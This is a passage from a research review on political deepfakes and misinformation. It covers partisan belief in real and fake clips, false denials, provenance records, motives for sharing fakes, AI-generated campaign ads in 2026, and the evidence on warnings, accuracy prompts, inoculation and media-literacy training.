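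Leaked footage of Barack Obama hinting at a post-election deal with the Russian president was real, but only 20% of the Democrats believed it was, compared with half of the Republicans. When shown a flattering real clip of Donald Trump urging Americans to take precautions against COVID-19, 81% of Republicans and 58% of Democrats recognised it as authentic. However, PoliSciData's *Deepfakes Fool Voters* reports no comparable partisan gap in how well people identified the deepfakes.

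It isn't clear why the gap appeared only for real videos. For the deepfakes, plausibility may have mattered more than party. Only 21% of people correctly identified a fake in which Hillary Clinton made an uncontroversial point about taxes, while 89% identified one in which Trump resigned before the election. The Obama footage had circulated for years, and Republicans may have been more likely to have seen it. Lucas interprets the results as motivated reasoning, but familiarity and different prior beliefs could produce the same pattern.

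Whatever the cause of this gap in belief, the participants were judging the clips without a reliable verdict. A Democrat who called the Obama footage fake was not rejecting proof that it was real, because the researchers had not yet offered any. The results show that authentic footage can need evidence of its provenance to be believed, but they don't show whether partisans would accept that evidence.

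### When politicians call real evidence fake

A politician caught on camera can try to exploit such doubts. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, ran five experiments with 15,287 Americans to test whether this works. Each participant learned of a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two from each party, had said something insensitive or embarrassing. Some watched the video and others read a transcript. Participants then saw either an invented response from the politician or none.

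The researchers wrote two kinds of false denial. One stressed how hard it is to know what is true when so much information is fake, and the other blamed political opponents for the story. Among people who had only read about the scandal, the two denials raised support for the politician by 0.17 and 0.21 SD on average across the experiments. Among people who had watched the video, the denial based on uncertainty had no detectable effect in either of the two experiments that tested it. The denial that blamed opponents had no detectable effect in February 2021 but raised support by 0.14 SD in November 2022, just after the midterm elections.

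When a politician falsely denied a written scandal by blaming opponents, support rose by 0.28 SD among people from the politician's own party and by 0.17 SD among people from the other party. Among participants who passed the attention checks, the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. If partisans believed only what suited them, the denial should have helped only among supporters. People from the other party had good reason to disbelieve it, since it cleared a politician they opposed and came from someone with an obvious motive to lie.

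The gain in support doesn't necessarily mean people thought the scandal was false. Some may have given the politician credit for fighting back. One experiment included a direct question about whether the politician had really made the remark. Among people who saw no denial, 44% believed the politician had, compared with 36% and 35% in the two groups that saw a denial. The earlier experiments used vaguer questions and mostly found no change in belief.

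False denials can succeed without any partisan motive. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, showed 182 people in Germany real footage of one of two little-known American state politicians slurring their words in a speech. Participants then read either an apology or a claim that the video was a deepfake. Those who read the false claim rated the politician's leadership ability more than a point higher on a seven-point scale (4.39 against 2.97 for one politician, 4.07 against 3.01 for the other). They were also more inclined to think someone had manipulated the video.

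The false claim raised leadership ratings by 1.22 points on average, but increased suspicion about the video accounted for only 0.20 points of that, or about 16%. Much of the rest may have come from the apology, which confirmed that there was something to apologise for. The experiment had no group in which the politician stayed silent, so it can't show how much a false claim helps compared with saying nothing. Schiff and colleagues compared denials with silence and found much weaker effects for video, but they collected their last data in 2022, before realistic AI video was common.

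The researchers who measured the dividend among Americans found in a further experiment that fact-checking could eliminate the politician's gain. So people respond, at least on average, to a reliable statement that the evidence is real.

### Would a provenance record persuade people?

A valid provenance record could give viewers a reason to accept footage they would rather reject. Suppose that every Republican thought the Obama clip was 50% likely to be real and every Democrat thought it was 20% likely, which were the average views in each party, and that a valid camera record is ten times as likely to accompany a genuine recording as a fake one. Such a record would raise the odds for Republicans from 1:1 to 10:1, or 91%, and for Democrats from 1:4 to 10:4, or 71%. The gap would shrink from 30 points to 20, and Democrats would now think the clip was probably real, though they would still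 doubt it more than Republicans.

Whether partisans would respond like that is an open question, because the most relevant provenance experiment did not compare congenial and uncongenial footage. *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (2023) reports that people changed both their trust in news content and their judgements of its accuracy after they saw information about its origin. But they trusted an authentic news image less, and judged it less accurate, when its provenance record was invalid than when the record was in order. An incomplete record also tended to reduce trust, whether or not the claim attached to the content was true.

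People seem to have confused the quality of the record with the truth of the content. An editing program that doesn't support the standard could break a genuine photograph's record, and viewers would doubt the photograph. People can make that mistake without partisan motives, but a damaged record would give a politician's supporters a convenient reason to dismiss real evidence.

Success could create a similar problem. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models how the spread of signed recordings affects the credibility of unsigned ones. Take an invented case in which 20% of political recordings are synthetic and forgers can't produce valid signatures. A detector catches 80% of the fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine recordings. If nobody signs their recordings, the chance that a recording is genuine once it has passed the detector is

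(0.8 × 0.95) / (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.95,

or 95%. If 90% of genuine recordings carry a valid signature, only a tenth of them are left among the unsigned ones, and the chance that an unsigned recording is genuine falls to

(0.08 × 0.95) / (0.08 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.66,

or 66%. A politician could no longer plausibly deny a signed recording, but could deny an unsigned one more easily than before. A bystander who films a politician taking a bribe on an old phone would then have weaker evidence, and supporters who doubted the video would have a sound statistical reason for some of their doubt.

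## Why do people share political fakes, and does it matter to them whether they are real?

A person can accept that a clip is fake and post it anyway. Most experiments on labels and verdicts measured belief. When researchers also asked about sharing, AI labels usually changed it less than they changed belief. How much a label can affect sharing depends on why people share.

### Four reasons for sharing

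Some people would post a deepfake of a senator taking an envelope of cash because they thought it was real. If they believed a label saying it was fake, they would no longer have that reason to post it.

Other people share a fake without considering whether it's real. They would have doubts if they stopped to think, so a label can remind them to do so, even if they know nothing about the detector behind it.

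Some people share the clip to hurt the senator's party or show friends which side they are on. Labeling it as fake doesn't change those aims, but it makes the clip less useful for either one. Viewers may discount the clip, and some may think less of the person who posted it if they care whether it is real.

Some people share the clip as satire, or as a symbol of what they think the senator is like. They may already know it is fake, in which case they learn nothing from a label. But the label can still help people who later see the clip without the context that showed it was a joke.

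Whether political content is real is irrelevant only to people who share it to attack someone, show loyalty or make a joke. The claim that motivated belief makes detection largely irrelevant holds for sharing only if these people do most of the sharing.

### Hostility or inattention

The best-known evidence that hostility motivates sharing comes from Osmundsen and colleagues' *Partisan Polarization Is the Primary Psychological Motivation behind Political Fake News Sharing on Twitter* (2021). They surveyed more than 2,300 American Twitter users and linked the answers to the news stories each person had posted. People who said they hated their political opponents were the most likely to share stories from fake news sites, and they chose stories that disparaged those opponents. Osmundsen and colleagues concluded that partisans attend to the "political usefulness of news rather than the information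 quality".

The study's great strength is that it recorded what people did, which most research on sharing does not. But it could not show that hostility caused the sharing. People who hate the other party probably also follow angrier accounts and spend more time on politics, so they see more fakes and have more chances to pass them on. The records of what people posted also don't show whether they thought the stories were true.

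Pennycook, Rand and colleagues attribute sharing to inattention, much as they did belief. People they asked to judge whether headlines were accurate told true from false fairly well, but truth made much less difference when they asked other people which headlines they would share. The gap may mean that people don't care whether a headline is true, or that they are thinking about other things as they scroll through a feed.

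To separate the two, they had some participants rate each headline's accuracy immediately before deciding whether to share it. Intended sharing of false headlines fell by about half, and they attributed that half to inattention. About a third of the original sharing came from people who mistook the headlines for true, and about a sixth came from people who had just called a headline false but would share it anyway. The last figure may be too low, since it's awkward to tell a researcher that a story is false and then offer to spread it.

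Taken at face value, these figures mean that a label everyone noticed and believed could stop up to five-sixths of false sharing. The fact-checker warnings that Martel and Rand tested cut intended sharing by only about a quarter. The materials differed, so the two numbers aren't strictly comparable, but the difference is large enough that many people could be overlooking the warnings, doubting them or not minding them.

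In *Reducing Affective Polarization Does Not Affect False News Sharing or Truth Discernment*, Calianos, Seo and colleagues tested directly whether hostility toward the other party affects news sharing. Their 785 participants were Americans who share political content on Facebook or Twitter. Participants played two rounds of a money game with a stranger from the other party, who was really a computer program. The stranger either gave them $8 in both rounds or gave them nothing, and cited the participant's party as a reason. Participants then rated how likely they were to share true and false headlines, from 1 (extremely unlikely) to 6 (extremely likely).

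The generous stranger made people less hostile. The gap between their feelings towards the two parties was 0.15 SD smaller than among people who got nothing, which the researchers equate to undoing about seven years of rising polarisation in the United States. But people didn't become less willing to share false headlines. On average, they rated their willingness 0.12 points higher after the generous stranger than after the mean one (95% interval −0.05 to 0.28).

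Oddly, after meeting the generous stranger, people were 0.22 points more willing to share falsehoods that suited the other party, while their willingness to share falsehoods that suited their own hardly changed. If this result is real, the stranger's kindness made them more even-handed about spreading false news. But it may not be, because none of the experiment's effects on sharing remains significant after correcting for the number of tests.

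The experiment weakens Osmundsen's account less than the paper's title suggests. It reduced hostility by only 0.15 SD. If the effect of hostility is proportional, the data are still consistent with a reduction of a full standard deviation cutting false sharing by about a third of a point. Congeniality mattered far more. After the mean stranger, people rated congenial falsehoods a full point higher than uncongenial ones. Two rounds with a pleasant opponent also do not change what a person's own followers like to read.

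Half the participants saw a reminder about accuracy, which modestly widened the gap between their willingness to share true headlines and false ones. This slightly favours inattention as an explanation, but the result has the same weakness after correction.

### Sharing for an audience

What people share seems to depend a good deal on how they expect their followers to react. *Motivations to connect with like-minded audiences increase partisan sharing on social media* (Marie and Petersen, 2025) combined a field study of 1,308 Twitter users with two online experiments. People shared news that suited their party when they expected like-minded followers to approve, and held back when they expected to upset followers who disagreed. *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden) found that posts about political opponents were substantially more likely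 to be shared, and that this effect was much stronger than that of emotional language. Partisans can therefore expect a reward for attacking the other side even if they feel little hatred themselves.

The effect of a label therefore depends on who sees the post. Sharing a clip marked as fake might be embarrassing in front of a mixed audience, but it might not be in a group chat where everyone wants the senator to lose.

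Some people tailor falsehoods to an audience without any political motive. Thaler (2023), in *The Supply of Motivated Beliefs*, paired senders with receivers and told each sender the correct answer to a factual question, such as whether gun reform had reduced homicides. The sender chose whether to pass on the true answer or the false one, and the receiver rated how likely the message was to be true. Only some senders earned more when the receiver rated them as truthful; the rating did not affect the others' pay.

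The senders who were paid for being rated truthful lied more, even though honesty would have been a reasonable strategy. Paying them this way raised the rate of false messages by 7.3 percentage points, or 34%, which implies a rise from about 21% to 29%. These senders were 7.1 points more likely to send the false answer when it suited the receiver's party than when the true answer did, even when receivers' stated prior beliefs were the same. Senders with nothing to gain did not tailor their messages this way. Receivers rated both kinds of sender as equally truthful.

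In a second experiment, Thaler used a type of question from his earlier work, where a message carries no information about its own reliability. The tailoring was twice as large, at 14.5 points. When the question was political, most senders were also willing to pay to learn a receiver's party, and they used this information to send more falsehoods.

Thaler's senders knew the truth and ignored it, as the strong thesis predicts, but they cared a great deal about whether their messages *seemed* true. A verdict that receivers trusted would have taken away their profit. Detection could therefore discourage this kind of sharing without changing the sender's character or politics. It would work less well if receivers dismissed unwelcome verdicts, but the experiments with partisan fact-checkers and ChatGPT's assessments suggest that people give them at least some weight.

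### Conflict, age and belief

People in a serious conflict have stronger reasons to spread falsehoods about an enemy than Americans playing a money game. For *Information battleground* (2023), Mazepus, Osmundsen and colleagues surveyed 1,615 Ukrainians from towns and cities in December 2020, after Russia had annexed Crimea but before the full invasion. Each participant read three negative false headlines, all about either Russia, the European Union or Tanzania, and said whether they believed them and wanted to share them.

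Participants who saw more conflict between Ukraine and Russia were more likely to endorse the falsehoods about Russia and less likely to endorse those about the European Union, so they weren't just more willing to believe any bad news. The pattern held after the researchers controlled for national identity and political knowledge.

The researchers randomised which headlines people read, but not how much conflict they perceived. A Ukrainian who remembered Crimea had decent evidence that Russia behaves badly, and might find a damaging story about Russia plausible for that reason alone. The study's main conclusion also covers believing and sharing together, so it can't show that anyone passed on a story they doubted. Mazepus and colleagues recommend reducing conflict to limit falsehoods. That may be right, but the American experiment suggests that sharing doesn't necessarily fall when hostility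 does.

Users over 50 shared 80% of the fake news on Twitter, and Facebook users over 65 shared almost seven times as much as those under 30 during the 2016 election, according to earlier research cited in CU Boulder's *Older adults share more political misinformation. Here's why* (2025). A common explanation is that older people are easier to fool.

By contrast, Ramos and Van Boven (2026) found in *The age of misinformation* that age did not reliably predict discernment, either in what people would share or in what they judged accurate. Age did predict partisan bias in both, and differences in income, education or analytical thinking did not account for this. They studied 697 Brazilians and 1,716 Americans around their countries' 2022 elections, using the same signal detection approach as Sultan and colleagues. Ben Lyons, in research reported by Harvard Gazette (2026), likewise found that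 adults over 60 were on average about as sceptical of false headlines as younger people, though more likely to read and share misinformation.

Because the bias appeared in accuracy judgements too, many older partisans who share a fake that suits their politics may sincerely think it is true. Van Boven told CU Boulder that they "had different standards of evaluating evidence" for each side, and the study does not conclude that they share fake news knowingly. Better evidence can partly offset a low threshold for accepting claims that suit their politics, especially in people who can still tell true news from false. However, the surveys can't show that people grow more biased as they age. They compared people of different ages at one time, so differences between 70-year-olds and 25-year-olds in 2022 could reflect their generation rather than their age.

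### People who admit sharing falsehoods

A minority of people say, when asked directly, that they share things they don't believe. In *Who knowingly shares false political information online?* (Littrell and colleagues, 2023), 14% of 2,001 Americans surveyed agreed that they post political claims online despite believing that these "may be false". In a British survey by Loughborough University, 17.3% of people who shared news on social media admitted having shared a story that they thought at the time was made up.

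Neither figure measures the share of fakes that people post knowingly. Someone who did it once counts the same as someone who does it daily. "May be false" also covers a person who is 70% sure a story is right, and the British respondents could have shared an invented story to mock or correct it. Some people who share fakes knowingly surely deny it, too.

The people who agreed with the American statement scored higher on a "need for chaos", meaning a wish to see the political order torn down, and on sadism and other antisocial traits. They were also more likely to say they had been cruel to people online "just for kicks". They don't look like ordinary partisans, since neither political identity nor strength of partisanship predicted their answers. They also felt warmer toward Joe Biden, Donald Trump, both parties and, most strongly, Vladimir Putin and extremist groups. Careless respondents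 who give high answers to everything would produce some of that pattern, so the true share who agree could be lower than 14%.

If the finding holds, deliberately sharing falsehoods is a different problem from motivated belief. Calianos and colleagues found a hint of the same split. Their accuracy reminder improved what people with a low need for chaos were willing to share, but had no measurable effect on people with a high one. Littrell and colleagues point out that such reminders do little for people who don't care about accuracy, and suggest that platforms reduce the attention these people get from their posts.

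### A few accounts do most of the sharing

Averages across survey participants can also mislead because a few people share most of the links to fake news sites. In *Fake news on Twitter during the 2016 U.S. presidential election* (2019), Grinberg and colleagues matched Twitter accounts to American voter records and found that 0.1% of the users accounted for nearly 80% of the shares from fake news sites. In *Supersharers of fake news on Twitter* (2024), Baribi-Bartov, Swire-Thompson and Grinberg did the same for 664,391 voters in the 2020 election and found that 2,107 of them, or 0.3%, shared 80% of the links to such sites. These 2,107 people were disproportionately older, female and Republican.

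A survey experiment with 1,000 participants would include about three people like that, if they agreed to take part. Suppose a label halves sharing among everyone else and has no effect on the 0.3%. The experiment would show a reduction of nearly 50%, but total sharing on the platform would fall by only 10%, because the other 99.7% had produced only a fifth of the shares.

The number of posts from these few accounts doesn't reveal their motives. They might be zealots who believe everything they post. A label can also be useful without changing what they do, because it can change how their followers react to the same posts. Both studies counted links to unreliable websites rather than synthetic media, and they predate cheap AI video. A convincing clip can spread without prolific accounts if thousands of people each share it once.

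### Campaigns that defend their own fakes

In 2026, several American campaigns published synthetic videos of their opponents and defended them on grounds unrelated to whether the footage was real.

In March the National Republican Senatorial Committee, which campaigns for Republican Senate candidates, released an ad in which an AI-generated James Talarico, the Democratic candidate in Texas, reads out posts from X. Talarico wrote the posts, but the footage of him reading them is fabricated, as PolitiFact explains. The ad includes the words "AI GENERATED", according to the television station KEYT. The committee presented the ad as a record of his "extreme statements praising transgenderism, twisting Christian beliefs, and advocating for open borders", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Senate GOP uses James Talarico's words against him with deepfake attack ad* (2026).

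Talarico's opponent, Texas attorney general Ken Paxton, released a more realistic ad in September, in which another synthetic Talarico delivered remarks about God, Christianity and biological sex. The remarks were based on real ones, but the ad changed some of the wording and sometimes removed the context, according to *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026). *Paxton's AI-Heavy Ad Leaves Out Context of Talarico Remarks About Christianity* (Gore, 2026) also found context missing.

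Paxton's sympathisers pointed to Talarico's real remarks. Blaze Media's *Ken Paxton finally hits back* (2026) praised Paxton for using "Talarico's own words", although it also described the AI Talarico as reading "a fictional monologue". Talarico's spokesman, JT Ennis, told the San Antonio Current that opponents were using deepfakes to "literally put words in James' mouth".

An "AI-generated" label doesn't settle this dispute, because a supporter can agree that software made the video and still say that Talarico holds these views. Viewers would need to know which sentences he spoke, what the campaign changed and what he was talking about at the time. No detector can determine that from the file, and reporters had to go back to the original remarks to find it.

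The label may have some effect on the sponsor. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Walker that Paxton would probably have done better to present the quotations on their own, because voters on both sides distrust AI. Brennen likewise found that AI labels hurt the candidates who run the ads. But the philosopher Cailin O'Connor warned in the same article that viewers who recognise a fake may still feel worse about the person in it, as viewers of the fake Pelosi speech did.

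New York Democrats asked election officials to investigate an AI ad by Bruce Blakeman, the Republican candidate for governor, because they said it lacked the required labels. He answered that it was satire. Some AI videos plainly are, and Walker gives the example of cartoonish ads for Spencer Pratt, a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles, which worked more like memes than deepfakes. But anyone whose fake has been exposed can say it was a joke. A label attached from the start makes that claim easier to check, because it does much more harm to a video that needs to fool viewers than to one they are expected to recognise as a joke.

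Such ads have become common enough that The Texas Tribune (2026) described the state's primary campaign as shaped by AI, with candidates using it to mock their opponents. But these cases provide very little evidence of how often ordinary people share a fake they know to be fake. The campaigns made the videos to win elections, and their public statements were part of that effort. A voter may have shared an ad for reasons other than those a spokesman gave in defending it. Some people who reposted the Paxton video may have thought Talarico was really speaking.

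News coverage also overrepresents defiance, because a politician who insists on keeping a fake online is more newsworthy than an ordinary user who quietly deletes one. To estimate how common each response is, researchers would have to find a representative sample of people who had shared a synthetic clip, tell them it was fake, and count how many took it down.

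## Do prompts, inoculation and media literacy work before people believe or share?

Labels and fact-checks can help only after someone has identified a particular fake, and by then many people may have watched or shared it. Other demand-side interventions, which change how audiences judge or share content rather than its production or distribution, can reach people before they see a fake. Researchers have tried warning people that deepfakes exist, reminding them to think about accuracy, teaching them how manipulation works and training them to spot fakes by eye. If people simply believe and share what suits them, none of these should have much effect on content that fits their views.

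### General warnings about deepfakes

Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022), in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, tested the simplest approach, telling people that deepfakes exist. In their first experiment, 1,396 Americans watched either a real video or a deepfake version of it, in which an actor posing as a politician promised to make doctors try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine. Half also read a warning that computers could now make people appear to say things they had never said, but it did not mention this video.

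The warning raised the share of viewers who identified the deepfake as a deepfake from 24% to 35%. But suspicion of the real recording rose at least as much as suspicion of the deepfake (0.73 versus 0.5 points on a seven-point scale).

In the second experiment, 1,925 people watched genuine footage from 2002 in which Mitt Romney, a Republican, promised to protect abortion rights. The same warning again raised the share who called the video a deepfake, from 24% to 35%, this time wrongly. Warned viewers were also 14 percentage points less likely to say that Romney had ever supported access to abortion. Clark and Lewandowsky's generic warning also weakened the effect of both a real confession and a fake one. Ternovski and colleagues note that they tested an alarming message placed right above the video, and that other ways of informing people may do less damage.

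Even when researchers test real items as well as fakes, comparing the two acceptance rates can mislead them. Suppose someone has a discernment of 1.0, slightly below the average that Sultan and colleagues found, and a threshold so low that they accept 93% of true items and 69% of false ones, a gap of 24 percentage points. If a warning moves their threshold to the midpoint between the two bell curves, they accept 69% of true items and 31% of false ones. The gap grows to 38 points, although the person is no better at telling true from false. A second warning that raised the threshold by the same amount would bring the gap back down to 24 points. Signal detection theory avoids this error because it estimates the distance between the curves, which measures discernment, separately from the threshold.

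### Accuracy prompts

An accuracy prompt asks people to consider whether something is true, without telling them which items are false. It can only help people who already have doubts, or would if they stopped to think. Someone who is sure that a deepfake is real will still be sure after the prompt, and may share it.

In the survey experiments on inattention, asking people to rate each headline before saying whether they would share it cut intended sharing of false headlines by about half. Lighter prompts have a much smaller effect. In *Understanding and combatting misinformation across 16 countries on six continents*, researchers showed each participant ten true and ten false headlines about COVID-19. *Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads* (Lin and Pennycook, 2024) reports that a prompt in that study reduced sharing of the false headlines by 9.4%.

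The American Psychological Association says that prompts have a small effect on average and that replications have had mixed results. Prompts did not help in countries where people believed more of the misinformation, which is what one would expect if prompts work by drawing on doubts people already have. They also had no effect on a sample of American conservatives and Spanish far-right voters. The reason could be motivated resistance, or those participants may have had fewer doubts about the false claims to begin with.

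The best test on congenial content is the fourth experiment in Gawronski, Ng and Luke's *Truth Sensitivity and Partisan Bias in Responses to Misinformation*. It asked 569 Americans, about half Democrats and half Republicans, which political headlines they would share. Without a prompt, people were no more willing to share true headlines than false ones. Those who first judged each headline's accuracy were slightly more discerning about what they would share, by about 0.2 SD (calculated, like the next two figures, from the published statistics).

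The prompt had a much larger effect on people's threshold for sharing, which rose by about 0.65 SD. It rose most for congenial headlines, which partisans had been most willing to share, so partisan bias in sharing fell by about half an SD. This counts against the strong thesis. But partisans became less willing to share true congenial headlines as well as false ones, and most of the change came from this general caution.

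Prompts also have some effect on real platforms. In *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online* (2021), Pennycook and colleagues sent Twitter users a private message about accuracy, and the users shared news from better sources over the next 24 hours.

Lin and Pennycook report two much larger tests that used advertisements. In early 2023, a team at Meta replaced some ads with accuracy prompts for half of the 33 million American Facebook users in its experiment. The prompts made a difference only to the 6.5% of users who had shared misinformation in the week before the experiment. In the hour after the first prompt, these users were 2.6% less likely to share any misinformation than similar users who saw an ordinary ad. Their other sharing did not fall significantly. Over the full three weeks, when people saw about three prompts on average, the researchers detected no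 effect.

An academic team prompted people more often on Twitter. They showed about three ads a day, drawn from 50 videos, to people who had recently shared links to low-quality news sites, posts about the "deep state" or hashtags from an anti-vaccination protest. Across three experiments with 75,763 users, the targeted users shared 3.7% less low-quality content than the control group. Only about 60% of the targeted users saw any of the ads, and the estimated reduction among those who did was 6.3%. The effect did not fade during the campaigns, which lasted 8 to 22 days.

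The effect on Twitter did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans. Neither team sorted posts by whether they suited the user's politics, but most political content that people share probably does, so the result is some evidence that prompts work on falsehoods that fit people's politics. It is weaker evidence that prompts improve discernment, because the proportion of low-quality content in users' tweets did not change significantly. A fourth experiment, on people who had not recently shared low-quality content, found no effect.

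Reductions of 3% to 6% are small, but ads are a weak intervention because people often scroll past them without reading. Lin and Pennycook suggest trying pop-ups, which are harder to ignore. Even with a perfect reminder, people would still have to judge whether a video is real, and a reliable label could help them do that.

### Inoculation against manipulation techniques

Psychological inoculation is modelled on vaccination. A short video warns viewers that someone may try to manipulate them, shows a harmless example of a manipulative technique and explains what is wrong with it. Viewers should then recognise the technique elsewhere, whatever the topic.

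*Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (Roozenbeek et al., 2022) tested five 90-second videos on techniques such as emotionally manipulative language and false choices between two options. In six survey experiments, 6,464 people watched either one of these or a neutral video, then rated social media posts, some of which used the technique. In the first five experiments, the inoculation videos improved recognition of the techniques by 0.50 SD on average, but improved discernment about which posts to trust by only 0.21 SD and about which to share by only 0.17 SD.

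The videos worked about equally well across the political spectrum. But their examples were deliberately non-political, including one from the cartoon *Family Guy*, to avoid provoking defensive reasoning. The result therefore doesn't show that liberals or conservatives apply the lesson to posts from their own side.

The researchers then ran two of the videos as YouTube ads, which about 967,000 people watched. Within a day, some viewers answered a one-question quiz about a manipulative headline. They recognised the technique it used about 5% more often than a matched control group. This was slightly less than the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance would matter.

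*Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds* (van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues, 2026) reports a far larger effect among young British adults who were shown a 19-second video about fearmongering on Instagram. In a poll about a single headline, 60% of those who had seen the video recognised emotional manipulation, compared with 38% of a control group. Five months later the gap was still about 22 percentage points.

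Selection may explain much of that gap. The researchers could not fully randomise users, and they polled only viewers who had watched at least half of the video. They had to target 188,137 users in the control group to get 403 answers, but only 45,285 in the treatment group, which suggests that the treatment group was more engaged from the start. The poll also offered only two answers and included no honest headline for comparison, so viewers who had become suspicious of everything would also have answered correctly.

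The five-month result is also surprising because other inoculation effects have faded quickly. *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour* (Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which the effect of the earlier emotional-language video decayed within 48 hours. The APA estimates that inoculation in general lasts at least a week, or three months or more with reminders.

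To find out whether inoculation changes behaviour, Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues selected 967,640 Twitter accounts for two ad campaigns, which showed users either the emotional-language video or an unrelated one. They found no meaningful change in what people posted or retweeted. But Twitter's advertising system exposed only about 7.5% of the accounts to the ads. If the video had cut the sharing of unreliable news by a fifth among those people, the average reduction across the whole group would have been

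0.075 × 20% = 1.5%,

which random variation could easily hide. The researchers also found that analysing different time windows could produce significant effects in opposite directions. That is a reason for some caution about the Facebook prompts, whose effect appeared in the first hour but not over three weeks.

In *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025) placed the video partway through a simulated feed to make sure people saw it, then recorded what 3,832 people liked and shared. The video reduced sharing of manipulative posts by 0.16 SD when the feed contained only artificial posts written to test emotional manipulation. That effect disappeared when the researchers added posts that used other techniques, and they found no effect on sharing with real tweets. People may learn to recognise a technique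 in a quiz but not think to look for it while scrolling. The test with real tweets may be too harsh, though, because emotional tweets are often honest, and a good lesson should not stop people from sharing those.

The pooled evidence shows the same difference between belief and sharing. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* combined 42 studies and found that inoculation lowered the perceived credibility of misinformation by 0.36 SD and raised that of real information by 0.20 SD. Inoculation had no significant effect on people's intention to share misinformation.

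Researchers still disagree about whether inoculation helps people tell true from false or only makes them more suspicious. An early reanalysis of experiments with two inoculation games found that players became more likely to answer "false" to everything, but no better at telling the difference. *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation* (2026), co-authored by van der Linden, covered 33 experiments with 37,025 people and found better discernment without a general rise in scepticism. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, calls this a direct rebuttal.

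In another analysis, which pooled individual data from 30 experiments, inoculation and media literacy training made people more skeptical overall but no better at telling true from false. Fewer than 3,000 of its 30,530 participants had received inoculation alone, so the larger reanalysis is better evidence on that method. Still, because the two analyses disagree, the gain in skill should not be treated as settled.

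A simpler limitation is that synthetic media may not contain the emotional language or false choices that viewers have learned to recognise. A fabricated video of a politician calmly admitting to a bribe, for example, might contain neither, so these viewers would find nothing wrong with it.

### Media literacy tips and courses

Media literacy training teaches people to check claims and sources, and ranges from a list of tips to a course lasting weeks. In one trial that Roozenbeek and van der Linden's team cite, tips improved detection of false headlines by 0.20 standard deviations. The APA reports that digital literacy training helped Americans and highly educated Indians tell mainstream news from false news, but was broadly ineffective in rural India. In two studies, the benefits were still present after three weeks, but faded over time.

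Longer courses are more likely to work. The APA cites a meta-analysis of 28 health-related programmes in which those lasting five hours or more were more likely to be effective than those lasting under an hour. However, one eight-week online course had no effect, either immediately or six months later.

The Facebook experiment also tested tips in the field on a large scale, by showing some users images with advice on thinking critically before sharing. Among people who had recently shared misinformation, the images reduced the likelihood of sharing more in the next hour by 1.0%, compared with 3.4% for a nine-second video about emotional language and accuracy, though the difference could be due to chance.

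Tips may help less with deepfakes of politicians. Hameleers and colleagues gave people advice before showing them a fake speech, but the advice had almost no effect. The APA cites a study in the United States and the Netherlands in which media literacy combined with fact-checking worked better than either alone. This may be because a lesson encourages people to check, and a fact-check saves them from doing it themselves. If so, literacy training makes detection more valuable.

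### Training people to spot fakes by eye

Other training teaches people to look for flaws in the video itself. Ternovski and colleagues cite two 2021 studies, by Barari's team and by Groh and colleagues, in which some training methods somewhat improved people's ability to tell deepfakes from real videos. Barari's team found that the benefit depended on people's digital literacy, political knowledge and partisanship, and on what the deepfake showed. Groh and colleagues found that people did not improve over ten attempts.

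Those studies used fakes made in 2021 or earlier. Ternovski and colleagues made theirs in 2020 with software that learned an actor's face from still images and laid a generated version over the face in another recording. A careful viewer could look for the edge of the generated face. Newer systems can generate the whole scene, which leaves no such edge. The deepfakes that Rijsbosch and colleagues' coders recognised in 2026 still had other flaws, but a viewer trained to look for those flaws would miss a fake that had none.

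Training people to look for flaws can also give them false confidence. Someone who has learned to look for blurred edges may trust a video because it has none. Ternovski and colleagues describe the opposite mistake, in which a Pennsylvania police officer relied on his "naked eye" to decide that a video of cheerleaders vaping was a deepfake. Police accused a woman of making it, but forensic experts found no evidence of manipulation.

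Ternovski and colleagues suggest pointing people to context instead, such as a video's source. That advice should stay useful for longer because it does not depend on how realistic generated faces look. But it works only if viewers can find the source, for example from a provenance record.

### Comparing the interventions

Separate experiments are hard to use for ranking these methods because researchers chose different headlines and measured different things. *Combating misinformation* reports a megastudy, a single large experiment that tests many interventions under the same conditions. Its 33,233 American participants judged true, false and misleading headlines about health and politics. Many of the nine interventions improved discernment in what people believed and what they would share. This result would be unexpected if the strong thesis were true, although participants judged headlines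 rather than videos.

McPhedran, Ratajczak and colleagues (2023), in *Psychological inoculation protects against the social media infodemic*, compared inoculation, which teaches a general lesson, with tags that mark individual posts as false. They had 2,430 people in Britain use a simulated social media platform containing real misinformation. Both reduced engagement with the misinformation, but inoculation reduced it more. Wang, Phillips and colleagues' results suggest that this advantage may not hold in every feed.

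The table compares the main experiments. Effects are generally much smaller on real platforms than in surveys, except for the Instagram result, where selection is a serious problem.

| Intervention | Design | Effect on discernment | Effect on sharing | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General deepfake warning | Ternovski and colleagues: two survey experiments | No improvement; more doubt about real videos | Not measured | Not measured |
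| Accuracy judgement before each headline | Gawronski and colleagues: survey experiment, 569 people | About +0.2 SD in sharing decisions | Higher threshold, especially for congenial headlines | Not measured |
| Accuracy prompt ads on Facebook | Lin and Pennycook: field experiment, 33 million users | Not measured directly | Recent sharers 2.6% less likely to share misinformation | Seen in the first hour; undetectable over three weeks |
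| Accuracy prompt ads on Twitter | Lin and Pennycook: three field experiments, 75,763 users | No significant change in the proportion of low-quality content | 3.7% less low-quality content | Lasted through campaigns of 8 to 22 days |
| Inoculation videos | Roozenbeek and colleagues: first five survey experiments | +0.21 SD on average in judging trustworthiness | +0.17 SD on average in sharing discernment | Tested immediately |
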